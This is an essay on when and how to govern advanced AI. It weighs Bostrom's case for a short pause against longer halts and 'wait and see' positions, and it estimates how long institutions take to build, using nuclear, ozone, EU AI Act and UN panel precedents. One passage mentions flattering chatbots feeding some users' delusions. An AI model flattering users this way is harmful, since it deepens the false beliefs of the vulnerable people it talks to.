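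The constant death rate makes slow reform look worse than it is, because it overstates how many people would die during a delay. A yearly rate of 1 in 40 among 8.3 billion people means about 570,000 deaths a day, more than three times the 170,000 Bostrom himself cites. Forty years is a reasonable estimate of average remaining life, but most people alive today are young, so most of the deaths will come later than a constant rate implies.

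The correction makes a large difference. About 0.75% of the population now dies each year. In the table's case where the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the first year of waiting cuts the risk by about two percentage points. With Bostrom's death rate, the deaths during that year almost cancel the gain, and the best delay is only eight months. With the actual rate, allowing for the ageing of today's population, the best delay is roughly ten years. The nine-year ceiling rises to more than twenty years, and at an initial risk of perhaps 30%, a perfectly effective 35-year delay is better than immediate launch. These estimates are rough, but they show that Bostrom's case for haste depends heavily on a simplification.

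Medicine would also keep improving during a halt, especially one that allowed specialised medical AI, as Scher and colleagues' proposal would. Bostrom accepts that better treatments for ageing would justify a longer wait. If people expected the rate of age-related decline to drop by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would carry a smaller risk of death than a ten-year delay does now.

### Future generations and consent

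None of this counts people who haven't been born, which is one of the main objections from Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology and a long-time admirer of Bostrom. In *Full speed ahead!*, he also doubts that the model reflects what living people want. He thinks almost nobody would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000.

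Even a small concern for future generations makes the delay much longer. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for them. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, this lengthens the delay from eight months to eleven years, by which time the risk is about 6%. People would still expect to live another 1,008 years. If they would give up half their life expectancy, the delay is at least 28 years in every case Bostrom considered, though the sacrifice is pointless where safety research makes no progress.

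At the other extreme, suppose that only humanity's survival matters, and that disasters other than AI have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year. If AI risk again starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about 29 years. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented for illustration, but the result fits Bostrom's earlier work, which found that very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction.

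Bostrom replies that he was examining only one part of a complicated moral question. He also points out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. That's true, but a government can care less about future people than present ones and still care whether any exist.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Even people who consider only their own interests would disagree about a delay, since an 80-year-old with cancer can't wait ten years for a cure and a healthy 20-year-old probably can. Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and no existing institution could ask them. A worldwide vote is a strange demand, but anyone who takes consent seriously needs some way to obtain it. This is another reason to spend part of a delay on institutions.

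### What better institutions would add

Bostrom's main model assumes that AI either kills everyone or gives everyone the new medicine. Several readers questioned this, and one asked what would happen if only billionaires got the medicine. Suppose a successful launch lets a tenth of the population live for 1,400 years, while the rest live as long as they would have anyway. Average life expectancy is then 176 years, and launching still raises the average at any risk of extinction below 77%, but nine-tenths of people would be risking death with no prospect of a longer life.

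Institutions that share the benefits, or prevent a small group from seizing power, are therefore worth some delay even if they don't improve alignment. Suppose launching now carries a 20% chance of extinction and, if people survive, a 20% chance of a dictatorship that keeps the new medicine for itself. With Bostrom's high death rate, a delay of up to 18 years could be worthwhile if it removed both dangers, about twice as long as when extinction is the only danger. That is almost enough time for the inspection treaty in the 35-year calendar.

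Delay works only if institutions improve in the meantime. Governments had decades of warning about climate change and used much of that time badly, and a halt would remove the most obvious deadline for reform. The conditions that Scher and colleagues propose for ending their treaty would help, because they would give developers and others who want superintelligence a reason to press for the reforms.

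### How a pause could make things worse

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways for a pause to go wrong. Research could move to secret projects or less careful countries. An exemption for national security could give armies control of AI. If chips and algorithms kept improving, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ended, with no time for society to adapt. A pause that came too early might look pointless and discredit later ones. A surveillance system built to enforce the pause could remain after it was no longer needed, and a temporary ban could become permanent.

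A reader replied that many of these describe failed pauses, and that a successful one would also stop work on chips and algorithms. That is a fair defence of an ideal pause, but a government deciding whether to attempt a pause doesn't know whether it will succeed. Suppose the AI risk is 20% and the pause would last five years. At Bostrom's death rate, the risk has to fall below about 10% to make up for the deaths during the pause. If a good pause would reduce the risk to 5% and a bad one would raise it to 30%, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of a good pause is at least 81%. At the actual death rate, a chance of about 50% is enough.

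The dangers of a pause depend on who pauses. A company that is ahead can use its lead to work on safety without any new laws, and its pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Bostrom likes this option best, but the leading companies are only months apart. A government moratorium can last longer but carries more risk of bureaucracy and military exemptions. A tightly enforced international ban closes most of the loopholes, but that also makes it the most likely to become permanent. Bostrom thinks the United States and China might at least manage to suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

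Bostrom and the supporters of a long halt also disagree about when to stop. Bostrom would wait until AGI exists, because each month of safety research is most valuable then. Scher and colleagues would stop well before that, partly because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous abilities. Bostrom's schedule would be of little use to a legislature, because in many of his scenarios AGI should arrive sooner than it otherwise would, and the pause that follows is often too short to negotiate a treaty.

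## Wait until the technology is clearer

Supporters of a halt would delay the technology until institutions are ready for it. Other people, most of whom accept that AI is important, would wait to build the institutions until the technology is clearer. They think laws and agencies designed before then will probably be the wrong ones, and that the same money and attention would achieve more later.

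### A green light by default

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has long defended what he calls permissionless innovation. In R Street's *Weekend Interview*, he describes the opposite as "mother, may I" policy, where inventors need approval before they create anything. Many policies lie between the two, but in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), he argues that a government still has to choose whether to start closer to restricting new technology or to allowing it.

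That choice determines who has to produce the evidence. Suppose a start-up has an AI system that negotiates rents for tenants. Near a red light, the company has to convince an official that the system is safe before anyone uses it. Near a green light, tenants can use it until somebody shows that it does harm.

R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises Thierer's view that experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should still deal with specific abuses. According to Winter and Bullock, he would limit the government to enforcing existing law and helping industry regulate itself through "soft law", such as voluntary standards.

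The best argument for this default is that the harm from a bad product is much easier to see than the harm from a rule that keeps a useful product off the market. Newspapers report on the victims of a bad product, but the people who would have benefited from a blocked one never find out.

Waiting relies on someone being able to correct mistakes afterwards, which isn't always possible. A court can award damages for a bad rental contract, but it can't recall an AI model that its developer has published for anyone to download, and no company could afford to compensate for the harm from a pandemic. Thierer's exception for concrete threats could cover such cases, but officials need some expertise to recognise these threats in time.

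In 2017, Thierer, Castillo and Russell recommended patience in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, partly because AI was at a "nascent stage". That reason gets weaker every year.

### Hanson's case against starting early

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, the George Mason University economist argues more generally that "building up a field way in advance is crazy." He imagines people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy, and says they could hardly have done anything useful.

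His two reasons for waiting in ordinary cases are that people will know more later and that resources saved now can grow. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund for AI policy would be about 130 times as large after a century. After twelve years it would be only 1.8 times as large, and extra money can't always shorten a long lead time.

Hanson also thinks most useful safety work needs a concrete design. Engineers can ask what would happen if a particular pipe burst in a planned nuclear power station, but not in an abstract idea of one. In Overcoming Bias' *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he writes that such detail has usually been the key to controlling past systems. Most problems also appear on a small scale first. Each car crash kills few people, so a government can learn from the early ones.

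The amount of warning depends on whether progress comes in a few big jumps or many small steps, which Hanson calls its lumpiness. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, it has about a 5% chance of arriving within ten years, which would justify some work now. If it depends on thousands of small improvements, it might come 10% early, which is still 180 years away. Hanson thinks innovation in most fields, including computing, looks like the second case.

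He makes an explicit exception in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), where he accepts that early work makes more sense if one small team might soon build an AI that outgrows the rest of the world combined within hours to months. He considers this sudden, local kind of intelligence explosion, nicknamed "foom", unlikely.

Slow institutions are a reason to start early even if AI improves smoothly and everyone can see it coming. Hanson's own rule allows for this, since he says the time it takes to build a field should roughly match the time until people need it. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, so he saw very little worth starting. With Ord's median of 2038, the same rule favours starting now on anything that takes about twelve years.

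He still thought that ten people, or perhaps a hundred, should keep thinking about the problem, and that it might be time to set up a tracking system to show when larger efforts were needed. He worried that a bigger campaign would be a false alarm and make people ignore later warnings. Enthusiasts have been announcing the age of space colonisation for fifty years, for example, and most people have learned to ignore them.

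### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades and with people and organisations still in control.

They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and the slow process of learning to use those products. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because the large gains came only when they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how people worked. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because it was unsafe to let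 them learn by crashing.

If this pattern holds, governments will see the effects of AI while they can still respond. Rules written too early might also lock in categories that turn out to be wrong. For example, a law might label all AI in insurance as high-risk, even though one insurer might use it to decide claims and another only to read scanned forms.

Narayanan and Kapoor would build resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) gives examples such as helping hospitals and power grid operators find their security flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Screening makes a biological attack harder whether the attacker learned the method from AI or from a textbook. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more technical experts in government, transparency from developers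 and protection for whistleblowers, all of which are also in Winter and Bullock's plan.

They disagree much more with supporters of a halt. They would cautiously encourage open models and competition between AI developers, although they admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject expected-value calculations about AI risk, including any that weigh a reform's lead time against the chance of transformative AI arriving first. Car insurers can use records of past accidents and poker players can calculate the odds, but forecasters of AI risk can do neither, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard their probabilities as personal judgments. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. This is a good test for cheap measures, but it doesn't remove the need to forecast, because judging that it is safe to wait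 means predicting that change will be slow.

Slow adoption is also less reassuring about attacks than about jobs. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument but thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for large organisations to adopt AI. They argue that restrictions would gain only a few months before similar models became widely available, so governments should spend that time on defences. But they call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming, and their plan relies on that government improving.

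Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, have adjusted their position as AI has advanced. In November 2025, they and the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research, published a list of shared views in Asterisk, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if, within a decade, companies develop and deploy AI that can do virtually everything top humans can. Both groups expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. AI has since solved mathematical problems that make even the *AI 2027* team, which has shorter timelines, look too cautious on this point.

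In the July lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through AI improving itself. By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were calling for "dramatic institutional change" and starting a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards AI self-improvement. They still expect human organisations to set the pace of change, but their position now supports reforming institutions immediately, without assuming that superintelligence is close, rather than waiting.

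The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a problem that recurs throughout this debate. While a technology is new, a government can easily redirect it but doesn't know what needs changing. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that change is slow and expensive. Few people in 1900 could have predicted what cars would do to cities, and by 1970 millions lived in suburbs where they could hardly manage without a car.

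People who regulate early risk acting in ignorance, but by the time they know more, it may be too late to change much. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse and looking hard for signs that they were wrong. A government that can't tell which of two designs will work should choose the one it can more easily abandon.

The dilemma is mild if a technology spreads slowly, because there is a long middle period in which the effects are visible and people can still change course. Governments had decades to learn about electrical accidents while factories converted to electric power. In an intelligence explosion, the middle period might last a few months. Much of the disagreement about whether to wait is about how long that period will be.

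### Would anyone sound the alarm?

Institutions that wait need to know when to stop waiting. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no clear signal will come. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. In five out of eight groups of three, nobody responded, even when the smoke made them cough. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, the student responded 10% of the time.

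Yudkowsky thinks the silent students had enough evidence but were afraid of looking foolish. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, but an alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave. He sees nothing that could do the same for AI. He also argues that major inventions often seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the people working on them. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and the two flew in 1903.

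In a MetaFilter discussion of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, one reader objected that AI had the opposite problem, because people had been saying it was ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. This is Hanson's worry about crying wolf, and it was fair in 2017. Recent forecasts, however, have underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had expected less. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, did worst. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote in March that her January forecasts for software engineering were already much too conservative for the whole year.

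More evidence hasn't produced agreement either. On the same day in November, Lifland and colleagues brought their forecast forward to 2027, and Kapoor and colleagues reported that expert reviewers had firmly rejected research papers written by the leading AI agents.

Governments could make up for some of this by agreeing in advance on what will count as an alarm, as in an if-then commitment. But waiting works only if the alarm gives more notice than the lead time. Even then, governments would first have to build an institution to watch for the alarm.

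### Preparing for the wrong thing

In the late 1980s, American record companies were afraid of digital audio tape, which could make near-perfect copies of recordings. After years of bargaining between the record and electronics industries, Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992. The Act required digital recorders to block copies of copies and manufacturers to pay a royalty on each recorder and blank tape. Congress had foreseen mass copying, but digital tape never became popular, and people instead copied music on their computers, which the Act didn't cover. In June 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act didn't cover an early portable MP3 player either, and the file-sharing service Napster opened the same month.

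People who favour waiting often point to the internet instead. In 1997 the Clinton administration adopted a policy of letting private companies lead online commerce with as little regulation as possible, and American companies came to dominate the industry, bringing the growth that Thierer wants. But the government had already paid for much of the early network, and in 1996 Congress had protected websites from most liability for what their users post. That protection became entrenched in the way Collingridge warned about. Politicians in both parties have tried to change it, but Congress has added only one significant exception.

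AI may be particularly easy to misjudge in this way. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call the technical predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI up to 2026 "eerily accurate", but Kokotajlo later accepted that his predictions about society had mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections, while few expected flattering chatbots to feed some users' delusions. Legislators who know what AI will be able to do may still prepare for the wrong consequences.

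Covid-19 was a much larger test of preparation. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, produced by two American research groups and the Economist Intelligence Unit, scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, and Britain was second with 77.9. Both went on to have far more deaths per person than Japan or New Zealand, which had ranked 21st and 35th.

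Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* in 2022 and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted their government and each other had fewer infections. High-scoring countries also tend to have older populations and better death records. After adjusting for age and unreported deaths, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues found in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023 that countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality, though the United States was still an exception. Preparation probably helped on average, but a score based largely on plans and facilities is a poor guide to whether leaders will use them well.

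Britain's official Covid-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The country's main plan, written in 2011, was for influenza. The health service's general research capacity proved much more useful, although nobody had built it for Covid-19. In March 2020 doctors used it to start a large trial of possible treatments, and by June they had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

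### Losing what was prepared

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give its members expert advice. The office published about 750 reports and cost roughly $22 million a year. After Republicans won both houses in 1994, they stopped its funding to save money, and it closed in 1995. The law that created it is still in force, so Congress could reopen it by funding it again. Another congressional agency now does similar work, but it set up a dedicated science and technology team only in 2019. The additional technical staff Watney wants in Congress would partly replace the expertise it lost when the office closed.

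Pandemic preparation suffered a similar loss. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the Obama administration created a White House unit for global health security. The Trump administration merged it into other teams in 2018, less than two years before Covid-19. Former officials disagree about how much difference the merger made.

Something similar but milder happened to the US AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023. Nineteen months later, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, whose budget Watney wants to raise) and put more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. The centre still tests AI models, so much of the original investment survived. But anyone whose plans relied on the institute's first mission would have had to plan again in under two years.

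The lead-time condition leaves out the risk of such losses. If there is a 5% chance each year that politicians close a new office or change its purpose, the office has about a 54% chance of lasting twelve years and a 21% chance of lasting thirty. The 5% is a guess, but it implies an average life of twenty years, close to that of the Office of Technology Assessment. The lead-time condition gives the latest safe date to start, and the risk of loss is a reason not to start much earlier unless the office will do useful work in the meantime.

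### What fits and lasts

Protecting against one of these failures often increases the risk of the other. A detailed statute stays in force until somebody repeals it, as the Audio Home Recording Act has, but it can easily address the wrong problem. A team of experts can move to a new problem within weeks, but a single budget vote can end it.

Some preparations do fairly well on both counts. A hospital with good backups can restore its records after an AI-assisted attack, an ordinary attack or a flood, and the backups don't depend on a yearly vote in Congress. A legal duty to report serious AI incidents requires little foresight about what the incidents will be, though it does require staff to read the reports. Narrow bans on clearly harmful acts can also last, as the Geneva Protocol has.

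Expert staff adapt best and are the easiest to lose, so they need the most protection. The best protection is probably routine work that other people depend on. Few politicians want to close the agency that certifies aircraft, because airlines couldn't operate without it. A body that tests AI systems for hospitals and banks every week would be harder to close than one that only writes reports about a future emergency. But it might become too close to the companies it tests. The US aviation regulator let Boeing do much of the safety certification for its own 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months.

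Detailed designs for institutions in the distant future, such as Bess's UN Office for Emerging Technologies in 2150, are the least promising, because they need both an accurate picture of the future and decades of political support. People can still draft them now, since drafts are easy to keep or discard.

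## How long institutions take to build

A draft is useful only if somebody can turn it into a working institution in time. The lead times used so far, such as three years for a testing unit and thirty for a treaty organisation, were assumptions. Actual lead times range from a few months to several decades, and the stage at which delay occurs varies from case to case.

### Six stages of lead time

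To build an institution, people have to recognise a problem, agree on a design and obtain legal authority, usually through a law or a treaty. Then they have to hire staff, start work and learn from their mistakes until the institution does its job well.

Some of these stages can overlap. Suppose recognising the problem takes two years, designing the institution two, obtaining legal authority three, hiring two and learning on the job two. Done one after another, they take eleven years. If experts work on the design while politicians are still deciding whether there is a problem, and managers recruit while the legislature debates the bill, the total falls to seven.

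An institution can remain incomplete decades after countries agree to create it. In 1996 countries signed a treaty banning all nuclear test explosions, but it still isn't in force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, haven't done so. A preparatory commission has still built most of a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. But the commission can't send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty is in force, so it has no experience of running real inspections.

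### Nuclear weapons and the ozone layer

Governments recognized the problem of nuclear weapons almost immediately. Less than six months after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, the UN General Assembly used its first resolution to set up a commission on atomic energy. By the end of March 1946, American officials and scientists had written a detailed plan for international control.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the UN that June. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. By the end of the year the plan had little chance of being adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

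AI negotiations could fail in the same way. Two rival countries may agree about the danger, and even about much of the design, but still disagree about who should make the first concession. The country that is ahead will usually want the other to go first.

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency to promote peaceful nuclear power and check that nobody diverted nuclear material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into existence in July 1957, and its inspectors made their first visit, to a small Norwegian reactor, in 1962. For years they mostly checked material that countries had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, and governments approved stronger inspection powers in 1997. If the agency's job includes finding secret programmes, it took about forty years to build.

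The nuclear test ban took nine years. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing in 1954, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began formal talks in 1958. The talks stalled over how many inspections each side would allow to check for underground explosions. In August 1962 the Americans and British proposed a draft that excluded underground tests. The Cuban missile crisis came two months later, and in July 1963 the three governments agreed on the text of a similar treaty in less than two weeks. They agreed quickly by dropping the hardest issue, so underground testing continued for decades.

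The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, took slightly longer. Ireland proposed the idea in 1958, countries signed the treaty in 1968, and it came into force in 1970.

Recognising the threat to the ozone layer took longer than negotiating a treaty to address it. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but an international agreement in March 1985 set no limits on production. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Negotiators began formal talks on limits in December 1986 and finished the Montreal Protocol nine months later, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole.

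The first version of the Montreal Protocol required countries only to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. But it also lets members vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the result binds all of them without another round of ratification. In 1990 members agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline up to 1996. This voting rule may be the most useful precedent for AI in any of these cases. If an AI treaty limits the computing power used in training, that limit will probably be wrong within a few years, and members shouldn't need years to change it.

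### The EU AI Act and the UN panel

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had barely covered. The Centre for Future Generations points out that the Act took more than three years to pass and will be difficult to amend.

Carrying out the EU's AI Act is taking even longer than passing it did. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to start two years later. The EU has now postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, largely because the technical standards that companies need weren't ready. If the new dates hold, these duties will start between six and a half and just over seven years after the Act was proposed.

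The UN's scientific panel on AI has a much easier job, since it writes reports and has no power over anyone. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General launched an advisory body, which recommended such a panel. Governments agreed to it in September 2024, and CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* describes several more months of negotiations before the General Assembly settled the details in August 2025. The United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, and their terms began in February 2026.

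The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to the United Nations' (2026) summary, the panel found that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, "it may be too late to act on it." Writing the report took less than five of the 32 months since the advisory body's launch, and nearly all the rest went to choosing, negotiating and appointing. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

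### Lead times across many treaties

A few famous cases could be misleading, so a larger sample is useful. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose (2012) studied 88 regional trade agreements between 1988 and 2009 and found that an average of 28 months passed between the announcement of talks and a deal.

The number of countries matters a great deal. Moser and Rose use a model that estimates how likely talks are to finish at any given moment, if they haven't finished already. In their main results, doubling the number of countries multiplies that rate by:

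2^(−0.642) ≈ 0.64

Including countries from more than one region roughly halves the chance that talks will finish in any given month. Talks among twenty countries from several regions are about a ninth as likely to finish in a given month as talks between two neighbours.

Global trade rounds have also taken longer as the number of participants has grown. The 1947 round had 23 participants and took six months. The Tokyo Round of the 1970s had 102 participants and took 74 months, and the Uruguay Round had 123 participants and took 91 months. The next round, which began in 2001 with more than 150 members, never reached a full agreement. Other things being equal, a deal on AI between the United States and China alone should be quicker than a global one. But trade partners generally expect to gain from a deal immediately, which may not be true of rivals in an AI race.

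Once countries agree on a treaty, they still have to ratify it. KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, a comparison by an organisation that works on intellectual property, lists how long treaties took to come into force after they were agreed. The average was 4.1 years for 29 intellectual property treaties and 3.4 years for 21 others, which had a median of 1.9 years. Those 21 needed 22 ratifications on average, against eight for the intellectual property treaties, yet they usually came into force sooner. A treaty that needs many ratifications can still come into force quickly if governments want it.

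Adding the 28 months of talks to the median or average for the 21 other treaties gives roughly four to six years. This estimate is crude because it combines figures from different treaties. It is also probably too optimistic, because averages of completed agreements leave out talks that collapsed, like those on Baruch's plan. Even successful trade deals took anywhere from just under a year to more than ten years to get from the first talks to enforcement, according to *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation*.

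If the United States and China already wanted an inspection treaty, the legal work might take only four to six years. The 35-year calendar allows twenty years before such a treaty, so most of that time would be spent developing inspection methods, training people and persuading both governments to want one.

### What made the fast cases fast

| Institution | Clock starts | Legal basis | Work or rules begin | Total |
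|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Hiroshima, August 1945 | Statute in force, July 1957 | First inspection, 1962 | About 17 years |
| Partial test ban | Nehru's proposal, April 1954 | Treaty signed, August 1963 | October 1963 | 9.5 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Irish proposal, 1958 | Treaty signed, July 1968 | March 1970 | About 11 years |
| Montreal Protocol | CFC warning, June 1974 | Treaty signed, September 1987 | January 1989 | 14.5 years |
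| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | Proposal, April 2021 | Law in force, August 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028, if not postponed again | 6.6 to 7.3 years |
| UN AI panel | Advisory body, October 2023 | Resolution, August 2025 | Preliminary report, July 2026 | 2.7 years |
| DARPA | Sputnik, October 1957 | Directive, February 1958 | February 1958 | 4 months |
| NASA | Sputnik, October 1957 | Law signed, July 1958 | October 1958 | 1 year |
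| US airport screening agency | Attacks of September 2001 | Law signed, November 2001 | Federal screeners in place, November 2002 | 14 months |
| US Department of Homeland Security | Attacks of September 2001 | Law signed, November 2002 | Agencies merge, March 2003 | 18 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taskforce announced, April 2023 | None | First tests, by February 2024 | 10 months |

Some of the starting points are disasters and others are formal proposals, so they aren't fully comparable. But the gap between the fast and slow cases is far too large for this difference to explain.

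Each of the five fastest institutions needed only one government's agreement. A shock can make a government act quickly, but it doesn't align the interests of rival governments. Hiroshima was a much greater shock than Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, but controlling nuclear weapons required the Soviet Union's agreement, while Congress could create NASA without another country's consent.

The shocks seem to have worked mainly by ending arguments about whether there was a problem. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* describes a warning shot as revealing "the underlying significance of facts that are already available." American officials had known for more than two years that both superpowers planned to launch satellites. After the Soviet launch, funding rose quickly, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's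 basic research, had tripled.

NASA also had a head start, because it took over an aeronautics agency founded in 1915, along with its laboratories and about 8,000 staff. A government commission had recommended a homeland security agency months before the attacks of September 2001. The Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks, partly because the Justice Department already had a list of powers it wanted. According to Watney, the United States created most of its modern biosecurity system in the short period after the anthrax attacks that same autumn.

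Among institutions built quickly, the UK AI Security Institute is the most relevant to AI. It began as a taskforce with £100 million, and in October 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that it would become a permanent AI Safety Institute, the name it kept until 2025. It was testing models by February 2024, about ten months after the taskforce was announced and three months after Sunak's announcement. The taskforce recruited researchers from universities and AI companies, and it started work without waiting for a law.

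### What speed cost

The institute started quickly because the government set it up without legislation. It therefore had no legal right to see companies' models, and could test an unreleased system only if the company agreed. A prime minister can create a body like this in months, but giving it the power to demand access takes an Act of Parliament.

The US Transportation Security Administration shows what can go wrong with fast hiring. Congress gave it a year to put federal screeners into airports, and it recruited more than 40,000 people. The cost of its main recruitment contract rose from about $100 million to more than $700 million, and the agency later dismissed about 1,200 screeners after background checks. An AI inspectorate would be far smaller, but its staff would see secrets that foreign governments want, so a similar share of bad hires could do more damage.

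The Department of Homeland Security combined 22 agencies and about 170,000 employees. Government auditors put the merger on their list of high-risk programmes before the department had fully opened, and some of its management problems were still on the list in 2025. The Federal Emergency Management Agency lost its independence in the merger, and Congress had to reorganise the agency again after the poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

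Mistakes in the Patriot Act, which passed in 45 days, lasted longer, partly because they were secret. The government came to rely on the Act to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, which the public learned only in 2013. In 2015, fourteen years after the Act passed, an appeals court ruled that it didn't authorise this, and Congress ended the programme.

The Pentagon gave DARPA, then called ARPA, control of American military space projects in February 1958, but within two years the agency had lost most of them to NASA and the armed services. It survived by finding other work, including early research on computer networks. Setting up a small research agency before anyone is sure what it should do is much safer than rushing through surveillance powers, because the agency can change direction and its mistakes don't bind the public.

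### Would AI open such a chance?

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks AI will probably disrupt politics before anyone builds superintelligence. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, he expects several years between widespread use of human-level AI and superintelligence, because companies will need time to adopt the technology, build data centres and make further discoveries. During those years, he argues, politicians will become willing to consider drastic measures, and experts will understand much better what is coming.

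Governments may also make terrible decisions. Leicht expects AI to put many office workers out of work, make countries without access to it feel threatened, and confuse governments that can't keep up. Voters might demand a crackdown on AI or benefits that the state can't afford. There may be so many warnings at once that nobody can tell which matter most, and a shock could come too late for a government to build the capacity to respond. Leicht thinks the period is dangerous because big political changes will be possible when governments are least able to choose them well.

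As Leicht acknowledges, this argument fails if AI improves itself so quickly that only a few months separate human-level AI from superintelligence. Part of the argument has also come true early, since AI has already produced shocks and political reactions without mass unemployment.

In the spring of 2026, the White House asked the AI company Anthropic not to give more customers access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* explains that the White House had no specific legal power to block the model. Dean Ball, a former adviser to President Trump, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime."

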